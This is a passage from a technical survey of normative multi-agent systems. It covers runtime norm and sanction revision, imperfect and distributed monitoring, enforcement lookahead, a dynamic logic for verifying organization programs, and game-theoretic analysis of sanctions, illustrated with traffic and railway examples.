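Their first paper on the subject, *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), defines three kinds of revision. Relaxing a norm means that fewer behaviours violate it, and strengthening it means that more do. Any other revision is an alteration. In one example, cars on a 10 km road may not exceed 15 km/h, and violators are fined 10,000 euros. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but the journey takes at least 40 minutes at the legal speed. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the minimum to 30 minutes. The designer could also apply the limit only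 in heavy traffic or only on the first half of the road.

Another solution Dell'Anna and colleagues mention is to keep the limit and cut the fine to 5 euros, so that more drivers break it. This may work, but it leaves a norm in force that the designer hopes drivers will ignore. Raising the limit achieves the same thing openly and doesn't penalize drivers for helping the system.

*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, describes a mechanism that automates the choice of how to revise norms. The organization records the context, whether agents obey each norm, and whether the system meets its objectives. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of success under each combination of context and obedience. When success is too rare, the mechanism picks the context with the worst results. If success is more likely there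 without a norm, it suggests disabling or relaxing that norm. If success is more likely when agents violate the norm, it suggests relaxing it. If obedience helps but agents often disobey, it suggests strengthening or altering the norm.

The test was a traffic simulation of the German town of Eichstätt, with self-driving cars making up 10% of the traffic. The council could require these cars to use an adaptive or a static navigation service, and could require junctions to use adaptive traffic lights, static lights or priority signs. This gave 12 possible sets of norms, including the empty set. The council could select a different set for each of four contexts (day or night, normal or extreme weather), giving 12⁴ = 20,736 configurations. The objectives were to keep the average journey time below 2.5 times the optimal time and to have fewer than four accidents a day.

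To save time, Dell’Anna and colleagues tested 84 configurations. They compared two search methods that used the Bayesian network with three that tried nearby configurations without using what the organization had learned. The table gives the average number of revisions before each method found an acceptable configuration:

| Required probability of success | Acceptable configurations | With the network | Without it |
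|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 64.9 and 79.7 | 68.9 to 88.5 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 5.1 and 11.9 | 18.8 to 24.5 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 0.8 and 3.0 | 11.2 to 17.9 |

The network saved many revisions when the designer's requirements were easy to meet, but few when only two configurations met them. Even those two achieved the objectives with an average probability of only 0.54. In a real town, each revision would be an experiment on the residents, and 65 would be a lot to impose on them.

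### Setting the fine to get the right number of violations

This first mechanism treated norms as regimented. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz used fines instead. They simulated a two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle, which gave four contexts. The objectives were reasonable journey times and fewer than 10% of cars at a standstill. The norm was a speed limit, and the organization could set the fine at 0, 1, 2 or 3 in each context, giving 4⁴ = 256 configurations.

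The simulation had four types of driver. One preferred to drive slowly. The other three preferred to drive fast, but would pay a fine of at most 0, 1 or 2 to do so. If the types are equally common, 75% of drivers have a reason to speed when the fine is 0, 50% when it is 1, 25% when it is 2, and none when it is 3. Fewer may actually speed, because traffic can hold fast drivers back.

The organization could stop all speeding by choosing the highest fine, but this need not achieve its objectives. If O means that the system meets them, then:

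P(O) = P(O | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(O | violated) × P(violated)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine is 2, drivers violate the norm 20% of the time, and the probability of meeting the objectives, P(O), is 0.5 when they obey and 0.8 when they violate. Then P(O) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56. To reach a target of 0.65, P(O) must rise by 0.09. Since P(O) rises by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 times any increase in the violation rate, that rate must rise by 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3, to 50%. At a fine of 1, exactly half the drivers have a reason to speed, so the mechanism lowers the fine to 1.

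Dell'Anna and colleagues call this method "sensitivity". A simpler method, "synergy", only works out whether violations should become more or less common, then tries the nearest untested fine in that direction. Across six scenarios, sensitivity needed 4.98 steps on average and synergy 14.73, while three methods that used no such information needed 31 to 209.

The hardest scenario had mostly cautious drivers and a very low speed limit. Only 10 of the 256 configurations were good enough. With few cars and an obstacle on the road, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%, so the system failed if every driver obeyed the limit or if many sped. Synergy needed 50 steps, more than every uninformed method except the worst, while sensitivity needed about 14.

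These results depend on drivers acting exactly on their preferences and on the organization knowing those preferences. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, extends the approach to several norms at once, such as a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. It still assumes an accurate estimate of the agents' preferences, perfect information about violations, and norms that don't conflict. The estimate could come from what agents declare when they enter or from how they behave.

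### Rewriting the norm itself

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz next worked with Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, two of the designers of N-2APL, on a method that does not require knowing the agents' preferences. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) presents this method, which revises prohibitions with a condition and a deadline, like those of 2009. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

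An evaluator outside the method, human or automated, labels each recorded journey as good or bad for the system's objectives. The method then treats a norm as a classifier that should forbid the bad journeys and allow the good ones. The norm's accuracy is the share of journeys for which its classification matches the evaluator's label.

Suppose a car drives at 80 km/h in the fourth kilometre and the evaluator labels its journey as good, but the norm forbids the journey. The method can correct this mistake by raising the speed limit, narrowing the condition or ending the prohibition sooner. It builds candidate norms from facts in the recorded journeys and chooses the most accurate one. Deciding whether a perfectly accurate norm exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and the method finds a good approximation instead.

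Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a 10 km highway with 1,500 vehicles each, on average half cars and half trucks. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. A journey was labelled good if it took under 450 seconds and the vehicle's peak carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. The method received only the labels, not these criteria. It started from randomly chosen speed norms, and average accuracy rose from 54% to 78% when it could alter them freely. Strengthening alone raised accuracy to 75%, and weakening alone to only 56%, because most of the random norms were too lenient.

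On journeys from a separate simulation without any norm, the improvement was much smaller, from 50% to 59%. The method had learned from drivers who were already responding to a norm, and their behaviour poorly predicted what drivers do without one. The experiments measured how well the new norms sorted recorded journeys, but did not enforce them to see whether traffic improved.

Agents' responses to a norm can even hide its faults. Suppose a very low speed limit slows everyone down and causes a traffic jam. Every driver obeys, and the evaluator labels every journey as bad. The data then contain only bad journeys that the norm allows, so the method can only make the limit stricter, when the designer should raise it. Dell'Anna and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest collecting data under different norms, and under no norm at all. The organization would then sometimes have to enforce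 norms that are expected to work less well, just to see their effects.

### Who controls the revision

Under the 2010 rules, the programmer has most of the control, deciding in advance what can change and under what conditions. Agents who can read the program know when to expect a change. Anyone who can alter the facts in a rule's condition may also be able to cause one, even without permission to change the norms directly. For example, with 40 papers, 24 reviewers and three reviews per paper, the average load is exactly 5 reviews. If one reviewer resigns, the load rises to 120 / 23, or about 5.2, and the requirement falls to two reviews per paper, which reduces the remaining reviewers' average load to about 3.5.

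In the later work, whoever defines success has the most control. In the traffic examples, this is the city council, which sets the objectives, while the system's designer sets the required probability of achieving them. In the 2022 method, it is the evaluator, whose labels the method treats as correct. An evaluator who labels every truck's journey as bad could produce a norm against trucks without proposing one. The vehicles learn the current norms and sanctions but not the objective behind them, so a driver could not easily tell whether a new limit serves safety, clean air or the convenience of a few residents.

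The agents have no say in these revisions. Dell'Anna and colleagues contrast their central component with an earlier framework by Miralles and others, in which assistant agents each propose a change and then vote. But where fines depend on estimated preferences, agents can influence the revisions by misleading the organization. If fast drivers who would pay 2 claim that they would pay only 1, a council that wants no speeding will set the fine at 2, and the drivers will keep speeding and pay it. The organization would eventually detect the violations, but the drivers would have gained some time.

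Dell'Anna and colleagues present sanctions as a way to control agents without limiting their autonomy. The claim holds for each decision, since a driver can still choose to speed and pay the fine. It is less convincing for the drivers as a group, because the organization keeps adjusting the fine until the desired share of them speeds. They themselves compare the mechanism to adjusting the agents' degree of autonomy to suit the system and its operators.

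As a safeguard based on the first principle of 2010, a change rule could adopt a revision proposed by the data-driven method only if the new limit stays within a published range and an authorized official has approved it. Drivers would then know in advance how far the limit could move and who had approved the change.

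## Monitoring: what the organization can and cannot observe

Every mechanism described so far depends on information about what the agents have done. In the 2008 language, this information is always available because one central program observes every external action and computes its effects. On a highway, however, the car determines its own speed, and the organization has only its cameras' reports.

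In their survey of norm specification and verification (*Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out that sanctions work only if the system can observe violations. The organization cannot block speeding on a highway, so enforcement depends on what the cameras can detect.

### When a monitor is good enough for a norm

In 2013 Nils Bulling, Mehdi Dastani and Max Knobbout dropped the assumption that a monitor can observe everything. They described a monitor by the histories, or sequences of system states, that it cannot tell apart. A monitor is sufficient for a norm if it always detects violations of that norm correctly. Checking whether a monitor is sufficient is no harder than model checking for linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about what is "always" or "eventually" true. LTL model checking is a standard problem in software verification,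 but it is computationally demanding.

They also showed how to combine monitors. Suppose trucks may not exceed 80 km/h. A speed sensor alone cannot distinguish a fast truck from a fast car, and a length sensor alone cannot distinguish a fast truck from a slow one, but together they detect every violation.

Bulling and his co-authors worked with infinite histories. A running organization has to judge finite ones, and Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, define monitors for that case, using norms with deadlines like those of 2009. A monitor has a finite set Φ of yes-or-no questions that it can answer about a state. Two states look the same to it if all the answers are the same, and two histories look the same if their states do at every step. Given a history and a norm, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

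- "violated" if every history that looks like this one violates the norm
- "obeyed" if every history that looks like this one obeys it
- "undefined" if some obey it and others violate it

The monitor is perfect for the norm if it never returns "undefined".

Their example is a road where cars may drive at no more than 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. Cars pass position 2 at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera there can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70.

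| Speed at position 2 | Faster than 70? | Under the norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Obeys | Undefined |
| 70 | No | Violates | Undefined |
| 80 | Yes | Violates | Violated |

The camera supplies identical data for the histories with speeds of 60 and 70, so even better software could not tell them apart. If the organization treats "undefined" as compliance, it misses the violation by the driver at 70, and drivers who expect this have less reason to slow down. If it treats "undefined" as a violation, it raises a false alarm about the driver at 60.

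Whether a monitor is perfect depends on the norm and on what can happen in the system. The same camera is perfect for a limit of 70, and would also be perfect for the limit of 60 if cars drove only at 60 or 80. Adding a question to Φ can reduce the number of undefined cases but never increase it.

The definition assumes that every answer is true. If the camera misreads a speed of 60 as 80, the monitor returns "violated", and nothing in the model indicates that the verdict might be wrong, because "undefined" covers missing information but not faulty readings.

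### Replacing the norm with one the monitor can check

If a better camera is too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. Alechina and colleagues give a method for finding the closest norm that the existing monitor can check perfectly. It uses two approximations of a condition φ, both written only in terms of the questions in Φ. The inner approximation φ⁻ is the broadest checkable condition that guarantees φ. The outer approximation φ⁺ is the narrowest checkable condition that φ guarantees. With c for the condition that brings the norm into force and d for the deadline, the replacements are:

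⟨c, O(φ), d⟩ becomes ⟨c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻⟩

⟨c, F(φ), d⟩ becomes ⟨c⁻, F(φ⁻), d⁺⟩

Each change makes the norm harder to violate. The new obligation comes into force in fewer states, more states fulfil it, and fewer states count as its deadline. The new prohibition also comes into force in fewer states, forbids less, and can end sooner.

In the road example, the prohibited condition φ is passing position 2 at 70 or 80. The camera sorts cars at position 2 into two groups, those going at most 70 and those going faster. The slower group includes drivers at 60, so not everyone in it is violating the norm. The faster group contains only drivers at 80. The inner approximation is therefore "at position 2 and faster than 70", and the speed limit becomes 70.

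The designer could also have written the norm as an obligation to pass position 2 at 60. The outer approximation is then "at position 2 and not faster than 70", which again gives a limit of 70. (The paper prints the faster group at this point, but its own definition gives the slower one.)

Alechina and colleagues prove that anyone who violates the new norm also violates the old one, so the organization punishes nobody unfairly. They also prove that no other checkable norm with this property catches more violations. The drawback is that the organization doesn't punish anyone who drives at 70.

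A designer who prefers false alarms to missed violations could prohibit φ⁺ instead, but that would be useless with this camera. Each group contains drivers breaking the limit of 60, so φ⁺ is "at position 2", and the organization would flag every car on the road.

Approximation can also change what a norm requires. In another example from the 2014 paper, a university requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work. If proper feedback always has these features, the obligation becomes one to send such a message, which a lecturer can do without giving proper feedback.

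Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But an agent that knows the approximation and cares only about sanctions has no reason to do more than it requires. The designer therefore has to judge whether the approximation would still serve its purpose if everyone did the minimum. For example, a speed limit of 70 might still make the road safer, but filler text doesn't help students.

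Finding the approximation can take a lot of computation, because k questions have up to 2ᵏ combinations of answers, or about a million for 20 questions. The 2014 paper shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The designer does this work only once, before the system starts. To detect a violation of a norm at runtime, the monitor only has to go through the history once and keep track of whether the norm is in force.

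### Several organizations with partial views

Testerink's 2012 thesis gives three reasons why it is often impractical for one program to receive every observation. That program's work grows with the number of norms and the activity of the agents, different parties may have to maintain different parts of the system, and sending every observation to one place is slow if the environment is physically spread out. All three apply to roads, where municipalities can set their own rules. Testerink therefore divides the organization into suborganizations, each of which observes and influences one part of the environment.

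Some norms then concern more than one part. Suppose that signs A and B stand 5 km apart, each with its own organization, and that cars may not average more than 100 km/h between them. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 180 seconds. Consider three cars:

| Car | Passes A | Passes B | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00:00 | 12:02:30 | 150 s | 120 km/h |
| 2 | 12:00:00 | 12:03:20 | 200 s | 90 km/h |
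| 3 | 11:59:10 | 12:02:30 | 200 s | 90 km/h |

Only car 1 violates the norm. But the organization at A records the same time for cars 1 and 2, and the one at B records the same time for cars 1 and 3. If the cars also pass the signs at the same speed, neither organization can identify the violator from its own data. Once A sends B each car's identity and time of passing, B can calculate all three cars' average speeds.

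Testerink, Dastani and Meyer study networks of this kind in *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, where each monitor has its own norms and shares observations over fixed channels. If the network has no channel from A to B, directly or through other monitors, the violation goes undetected even though the sensors have recorded all the evidence. The fixed channels also limit norm change. A change rule could introduce an average-speed limit while the system runs, but the monitors couldn't check it if the designer hadn't planned for the necessary channels.

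In his doctoral thesis, *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, Testerink (2017) develops several ways for monitors to cooperate. One uses progression, which rewrites a requirement after each observation into what remains to be checked. For instance, when car 1 passes A at 12:00:00, the remaining requirement is that the car must not pass B before 12:03:00. A can send this requirement to B, which then needs no other information from A. Testerink verifies that his model of monitoring reports violations correctly and finds every violation that a monitor could in principle detect at runtime.

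Even when organizations can detect a violation, there must be a way to decide which of them responds. If A and B share their data with each other, each can establish that car 1 was speeding, and the driver could receive two fines for one violation. The designer could assign all such fines to the organization at the end of the stretch. Other conflicts are harder to settle in advance, as when one organization lowers a speed limit to relieve a traffic jam and its neighbour raises one to keep cars moving. Testerink treats such conflicting interventions as a separate problem of control, which remains even if every monitor has all the data it needs.

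### Deciding in time to prevent a violation

An organization that blocks actions has to detect a violation before it happens. Under the 2008 rule, the organization looks exactly one step ahead. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) investigates how many steps ahead an organization needs to look. It assumes that the organization has observed the past perfectly and has a finite model of everything the agents could do next.

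The organization uses a guard, which is a function from the history so far to the set of permitted next states. Ideally, a guard prevents every violation, permits all other behaviour, and never leaves the system without a permitted next state.

One of the paper's examples, retold here with a truck, has six states. At a junction, the truck can turn left or right. The left road has no room to turn around, and after two stretches it reaches a bridge that trucks may not use. The right road leads to a depot where the truck can stay. As in the original, the system must move to a different state at every step, except at the bridge and the depot, where it can remain.

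| Steps ahead | Decision at the junction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permits both roads | A truck that turns left gets stuck on the second stretch |
| 2 | Permits both roads | A truck that turns left gets stuck on the first stretch |
| 3 | Permits only the right road | The truck reaches the depot |

With two steps of lookahead, the organization checks only the two stretches of the left road, which are both allowed. It detects the bridge only when the truck is on the first stretch, and by then it has no permitted state to offer. For some norms, the organization must look ahead as far as the longest route through the model that never repeats a state.

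For norms that can be stated as a set of forbidden states, there is a solution that needs less computation at runtime. Before the system starts, the designer lists the forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which all moves lead to a listed state. In the example, the list begins with the bridge. The designer then adds the second stretch, whose only exit is the bridge, and then the first stretch, whose only exit is the second. The junction stays off the list because the truck can turn right. At runtime, the organization only has to refuse moves to listed states, so one step of lookahead is enough. But the list is reliable only if the model is accurate. If a landslide blocked the right road, the junction would belong on the list too.

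One step is also enough, even without the list, if agents can always stay where they are and each starting state allows at least one way to obey the norm forever. The truck could then wait on the second stretch forever. This satisfies the formal definition, since the truck never crosses the bridge and always has a permitted next state, but it would never deliver its load.

Obligations without deadlines cause a different problem. Suppose the truck may wait at the junction but must leave eventually. No finite wait violates this norm, but if the guard always lets the truck wait a little longer, the truck can wait forever. To enforce the norm, the guard must at some point forbid further waiting, which in effect adds a deadline and rules out longer waits that the norm allows. Alechina and colleagues show that a guard can enforce such a norm whenever the model contains a way to fulfil it, but not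 always perfectly.

That result depends on treating waiting as a move that the organization can refuse, whereas a real driver could simply switch off the engine.

The assumption of perfect observation matters just as much. If the sensor at the junction couldn't distinguish trucks from cars, the organization would have to send every vehicle to the right or let some trucks get stuck on the left. The 2014 method resolves such doubts in the agent's favour when imposing fines. But if a bridge might collapse, a designer would probably prefer to send every vehicle to the right, even though this would inconvenience car drivers.

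### What better observation costs

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study how to choose monitors on a limited budget when each has a price and covers only part of the system. The choice is difficult partly because the value of one monitor can depend on which others are chosen. In the average-speed example, a sensor at A or B alone detects no violations, but the two together detect them all. A designer who bought sensors one at a time, always choosing the one that added the most detected violations, would have no reason to buy either.

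Communication can use more resources than the sensors' local work. On a highway with 101 signs, each passed by 2,000 cars an hour, a central program would receive 202,000 reports an hour. If each sign had its own organization, enforced a speed limit at that spot and reported only the 1% of cars that exceeded it, the total would fall to 2,020. But a limit on average speed between neighbouring signs would need a message about every car on each of the 100 stretches, or 200,000 an hour, almost as many as in the central system. Each message would still travel only to the next sign, and no single failure would stop all enforcement.

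Privacy is harder to protect for similar reasons. Testerink counts the location of vehicles as sensitive information and notes that restrictions on sharing data may rule out a central organization. To enforce a speed limit at one spot, a sign needs to identify only the cars that exceed it, but to enforce a limit on average speed, it has to identify every car and pass the data on, although most drivers have done nothing wrong. Progression doesn't solve this, because if B learns that a car must not arrive before 12:03:00, it can subtract three minutes to work out when the car passed A. Deleting the data as soon as the car has passed B would at least keep the organizations from building up a record of everyone's journeys.

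A designer could also use norm approximation to protect privacy, by choosing not to collect information that the sensors could provide. If the system did not identify law-abiding drivers, the designer would have to replace the average-speed limit with limits at each sign. Drivers could then brake for each sign and speed up afterwards, so the designer would have to decide whether catching them justifies tracking everyone else.

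## Proving that the rules work, and when sanctions change behaviour

Even an organization with perfect sensors can fail in two ways. Its program may not respond to violations as intended, or it may respond correctly while the agents go on breaking the rules. A programmer can check for the first failure by proving properties of the program, but whether sanctions improve behaviour also depends on the agents' preferences.

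### A logic for organization programs

Dastani and colleagues published a logic with their 2008 language so that programmers could prove properties of organizations written in it. It is a version of propositional dynamic logic, in which formulas describe what holds after an action. [α]φ means that φ holds after every execution of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that some execution of α leads to φ. Because ⊥ is never true, [α]⊥ means that nobody can execute α. The expression α; β stands for α followed by β.

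To the standard axioms of dynamic logic they add seven of their own:

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | ¬(p ∧ −p) | No state contains both a fact and its negation |
| Counts-as | condition → consequent, for each counts-as rule | Every state obeys the counts-as rules |
| Sanction | violation → sanction, for each sanction rule | Every state obeys the sanction rules |
| Regimentation | viol⊥ → ⊥ | No state contains viol⊥ |
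| Frame | pre ∧ φ → [α](post ∧ φ) | Brute facts that the postcondition doesn't mention stay the same |
| Non-executability | no precondition of α holds → ¬⟨α⟩⊤ | An action needs its precondition |
| Executability | pre → ⟨α⟩⊤ | If the precondition holds, someone can execute the action |

They prove that this system is sound and weakly complete for the models they define. Soundness means that every provable formula is true in all the models, and weak completeness means that every formula true in all of them is provable.

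They illustrate the logic with three properties of the train station, given here with the program's own names for the facts:

- Sanction follows violation: `-at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket → [enter](viol_1 ∧ fined_10)`
- Obedience avoids sanction: `-at_platform ∧ -in_train → ⟨if -ticket then buy_ticket; enter⟩(at_platform ∧ -fined_10)`
- Regimentation: `-at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket → [enter; embark]⊥`

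The regimentation formula means that a passenger who starts outside without a ticket cannot enter the platform and then board. Dastani and colleagues prove it in six steps:

1. By the frame axiom for `enter`: `-at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket → [enter](at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket)`
2. By the frame axiom for `embark`: `at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket → [embark](-at_platform ∧ in_train ∧ -ticket)`
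3. By the second counts-as rule: `in_train ∧ -ticket → viol_⊥`
4. By step 3 and the regimentation axiom: `in_train ∧ -ticket → ⊥`
5. By steps 1, 2 and 4: `-at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket → [enter][embark]⊥`
6. Since [α][β] is equivalent to [α; β]: `-at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket → [enter; embark]⊥`

The proof assumes as an axiom that `viol_⊥` never holds, so it cannot reveal an interpreter that fails to block actions. It checks the programmer's rules. If the programmer had left out the second counts-as rule, step 3 would fail.

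To verify a program with several agents, Dastani and colleagues interleave the agents' action sequences in every possible way. Two passengers with two actions each give 6 orders, and two with ten actions each give 184,756. The method also requires knowing each agent's action sequence, which an organization can't know if it treats agents as black boxes. Step 4 avoids both problems because it rules out a passenger being on the train without a ticket, whatever the agents do.

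### Two mistakes in the printed version

The formula for "obedience avoids sanction" is false without the extra premise that there is no fine at the start. Suppose a passenger outside the station still has a fine from an earlier trip. They buy a ticket and enter, which breaks no rule, but the frame axiom preserves the old fine, so `-fined_10` does not hold afterwards. This case never comes up in the original program, because nobody can leave the platform with a fine except by train, but the formula is supposed to hold in every state of every model.

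The choice of negation matters too. `-fined_10` is a negative fact that the organization must have stored, and the station program never stores it. With ¬, which only means that the fine is not on record, the formula covers the program's actual starting state:

`-at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ ¬fined_10 → ⟨if -ticket then buy_ticket; enter⟩(at_platform ∧ ¬fined_10)`

The axioms contain a more serious mistake. The executability axiom makes no exception for actions that the organization blocks. By this axiom, a passenger without a ticket can enter and then board, since being on the platform meets the precondition of `embark`. Steps 2 and 4 show that they can't board. The axioms thus contradict each other about the program's own starting state, so they can be used to prove anything, including that the passenger rides for free. The frame axiom also conflicts with the sanction axiom. When someone enters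 without a ticket, the frame axiom preserves the absence of a fine, while the sanction axiom requires one.

The soundness theorem therefore fails for the axioms as printed. One could repair them by restricting executability to actions whose results don't trigger a `viol_⊥` rule, and by exempting from the frame axiom any fact that a sanction has just changed. The six-step proof would still hold, because it never uses executability and applies the frame axiom only to facts that no sanction affects.

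### The order in which norms apply

Under the axioms, the counts-as and sanction rules hold in every state, but an interpreter has to apply them in some order. Aştefănoaei and colleagues compare four schedules. In their notation, α is an action, γ is an application of counts-as rules, ς is an application of sanction rules, and the star means "repeat any number of times".

| Schedule | When the rules apply |
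|---|---|
| (αγς)* | Counts-as rules, then sanction rules, once after each action |
| (α(γς)*)* | Both after each action, again and again until nothing changes |
| ((αγ)*ς)* | Counts-as rules after each action, sanction rules at some later time |
| (α\*γ\*ς\*)* | Each kind of rule independently of the actions |

The differences show up when a sanction causes another violation. In an example from Aştefănoaei and colleagues, a driver runs a red light and the system withdraws the fine from the driver's bank account, which takes the balance below the bank's limit. The overdraft is a second violation with its own fee. Under (αγς)*, the organization applies the counts-as rules before it imposes the fine, so it doesn't detect the overdraft at that point. But the overdraft remains among the brute facts. If the bank's rule depends only on the balance, the organization will detect the overdraft after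 the next action by any agent, unless that action is a deposit. In that case, Aştefănoaei and colleagues' conclusion that the bank's fee can never follow is too strong.

Under (α(γς)*)*, the fee follows at once, but the computation may never end. If every fee created a new debt and every new debt counted as a violation, the organization would charge fees forever without letting anyone act. Aştefănoaei and colleagues prevent this by restricting the form of the rules.

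When sanctions run separately from actions, even a correctly written sanction rule might never be applied. The programmer wants to prove a statement in linear temporal logic, roughly "if there is a violation, then eventually there is a sanction". To guarantee this, Aştefănoaei and colleagues add a fairness condition, under which the organization must eventually apply any rule that remains applicable. The condition sets no time limit, so a fine may come any number of actions after the violation. It also doesn't guarantee sanctions for brief violations. If the shopper puts the product back before the next check, the rule stops being applicable.

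They tested the (αγς)* version with the model checker of Maude, a system for running formal specifications. A model checker searches all the states a program can reach, instead of constructing a proof. Their passenger has a fixed plan of entering and boarding without buying a ticket. With the fine but no regimentation rule, the checker confirmed that the fine always follows, and it produced a run in which the passenger boards without a ticket. After they added the regimentation rule, it confirmed that this could no longer happen. But the system was now deadlocked, with the passenger stuck on the platform. The regimentation property holds even when nobody can travel, so a designer also has to check that the rules leave room for the behaviour they are meant to protect.

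### What agents can still do under the norms

In *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), Alechina, Dastani and Logan developed a logic for checking both of these. They start from a system without norms, M, described by its states and the transitions between them. They then add a set N of obligations and prohibitions with deadlines, like those of 2009. The result, the normative update Mᴺ, contains all the runs of M, with a sanction marked at each state where a violation occurs. If a norm is regimented, they instead delete any run that violates it. The update works on runs because a state alone doesn't show whether someone has missed a deadline.

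Their logic can limit how many sanctions a run may contain. The formula E≤ᶻFφ means that there is a run that reaches φ and incurs at most the sanctions in Z, where Z can list the same sanction several times. This allows two kinds of test:

- A liveness property, such as E≤⁰F φ, means that agents can still reach a desirable state φ without any sanction.
- A safety property, such as ¬E≤ᶻF ψ, means that agents cannot reach an undesirable state ψ for a price of Z or less.

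Suppose the railway replaces its gate with fines, so that being on the platform without a ticket incurs sanction a and being on the train without one incurs sanction b. E≤⁰F `in_train` is true, because a passenger can buy a ticket, enter and board without a sanction. With Z = {a}, ¬E≤ᶻF(`in_train ∧ -ticket`) is also true, because anyone who rides without a ticket incurs b as well as a. A second version of the logic covers groups and can express, for instance, that a group of drivers cannot block a road together without incurring at least ten fines, whatever the other drivers do.

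Alechina and colleagues show that checking such formulas for a single agent is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the known methods can take exponential time. Without sanction limits, formulas in the underlying computation tree logic (CTL) take polynomial time to check. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a general trade-off, in which more expressive norms make verification harder.

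These results establish which outcomes an agent can reach and which sanctions it would incur, but not which outcome it will choose. The passenger can reach the train without a fine, but may still prefer to risk one.

### Norms as changes to a game

Game theory represents that choice by assigning a payoff to each outcome. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat each way of implementing a norm as a transformation of a game tree. In their simplest case, an agent chooses between a legal move with a payoff of 0 and a forbidden move with a payoff of 1. Regimentation deletes the forbidden branch. Perfect enforcement, as they call it, keeps both branches but changes the payoffs so that some legal outcome is worth more to the agent than any violation. The agent can still break the norm, but doing so would be irrational.

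The 2008 language is only partly a case of perfect enforcement, though it has been cited as one. It guarantees that `fined_10` follows the violation, but `fined_10` is just a symbol, and the semantics does not ensure that the agent loses more from the sanction than it gains from the violation.

A simple sum shows what a fine has to achieve. Suppose that a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 10, and the railway catches a passenger without a ticket with probability p. Buying costs 3 for certain, and not buying costs 10p on average. A passenger who minimises expected cost therefore buys a ticket only if

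10p > 3, or p > 0.3.

If the chance of being caught is 25%, every such passenger travels without a ticket, and the railway collects an average of 2.50 euros from each, which is less than the 3-euro ticket price. In general, a fine f deters people from evading a price t only if f > t/p, where p is the chance of being caught, so with a 10% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed 30 euros. If passengers who are caught must also buy a ticket, the expected cost of not buying one in advance is 13p euros, and the detection threshold falls to 3/13, or about 23%.

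In the 2008 program, the organization detects every violation, so p is 1. Because of the gate on the train, a passenger who enters without a ticket must still buy one, and pays 13 euros in total instead of 3. This is more than enough to deter a first offence, but a passenger who could leave and return would not be fined again. With imperfect monitors, deterrence depends on the passenger's estimate of the probability of detection, which may be far from the true value.

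Grossi and colleagues point out that if a sanction is too high, nothing is left to deter someone who has already committed one violation from committing more. For example, if the fine for entering the platform took all of a passenger's money, they would have nothing more to lose by riding without a ticket.

When people impose the sanctions, the transformation adds a second player, who can punish or reward the first. In the example of Grossi and colleagues, the enforcer gets 1 for doing the job properly and 0 otherwise. The game then has only one Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice, and in it both players comply. But the designer gets this result by assuming that someone reliably rewards the enforcer.

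### When compliance depends on other agents

The ticket calculation considers one passenger at a time, but whether an agent benefits from complying often depends on which others comply. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) studies norms without sanctions, where a norm is a set of forbidden transitions and each agent decides whether to observe it. Each agent ranks its goals, and its payoff is the number of places it moves up that ranking compared with having no norm.

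In their example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time, and the norm forbids either to keep it when it could hand it over. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 doesn't | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer mutual compliance to mutual disobedience. But if one complies, the other does better by keeping the resource, so mutual compliance is not a Nash equilibrium. Even a norm that benefits everyone can therefore need a sanction. Here, the sanction would have to make keeping the resource less attractive than sharing it. Ågotnes and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any set of forbidden transitions would make compliance an equilibrium.

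### Designing norms for agents with known preferences

Economists call the design of rules that lead self-interested players to a chosen outcome mechanism design. Bulling and Dastani, in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, applied it to 2OPL in 2011. They describe an agent's preferences by a list of temporal formulas with values, and a run is worth the value of the first formula it satisfies. For a passenger, the list could be:

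((◇`in_train` ∧ □¬`fined_10`, 2), (◇`in_train`, 1), (⊤, 0))

Here ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". The passenger most wants to travel without a fine, would rather travel with a fine than not at all, and gives every other run a value of 0.

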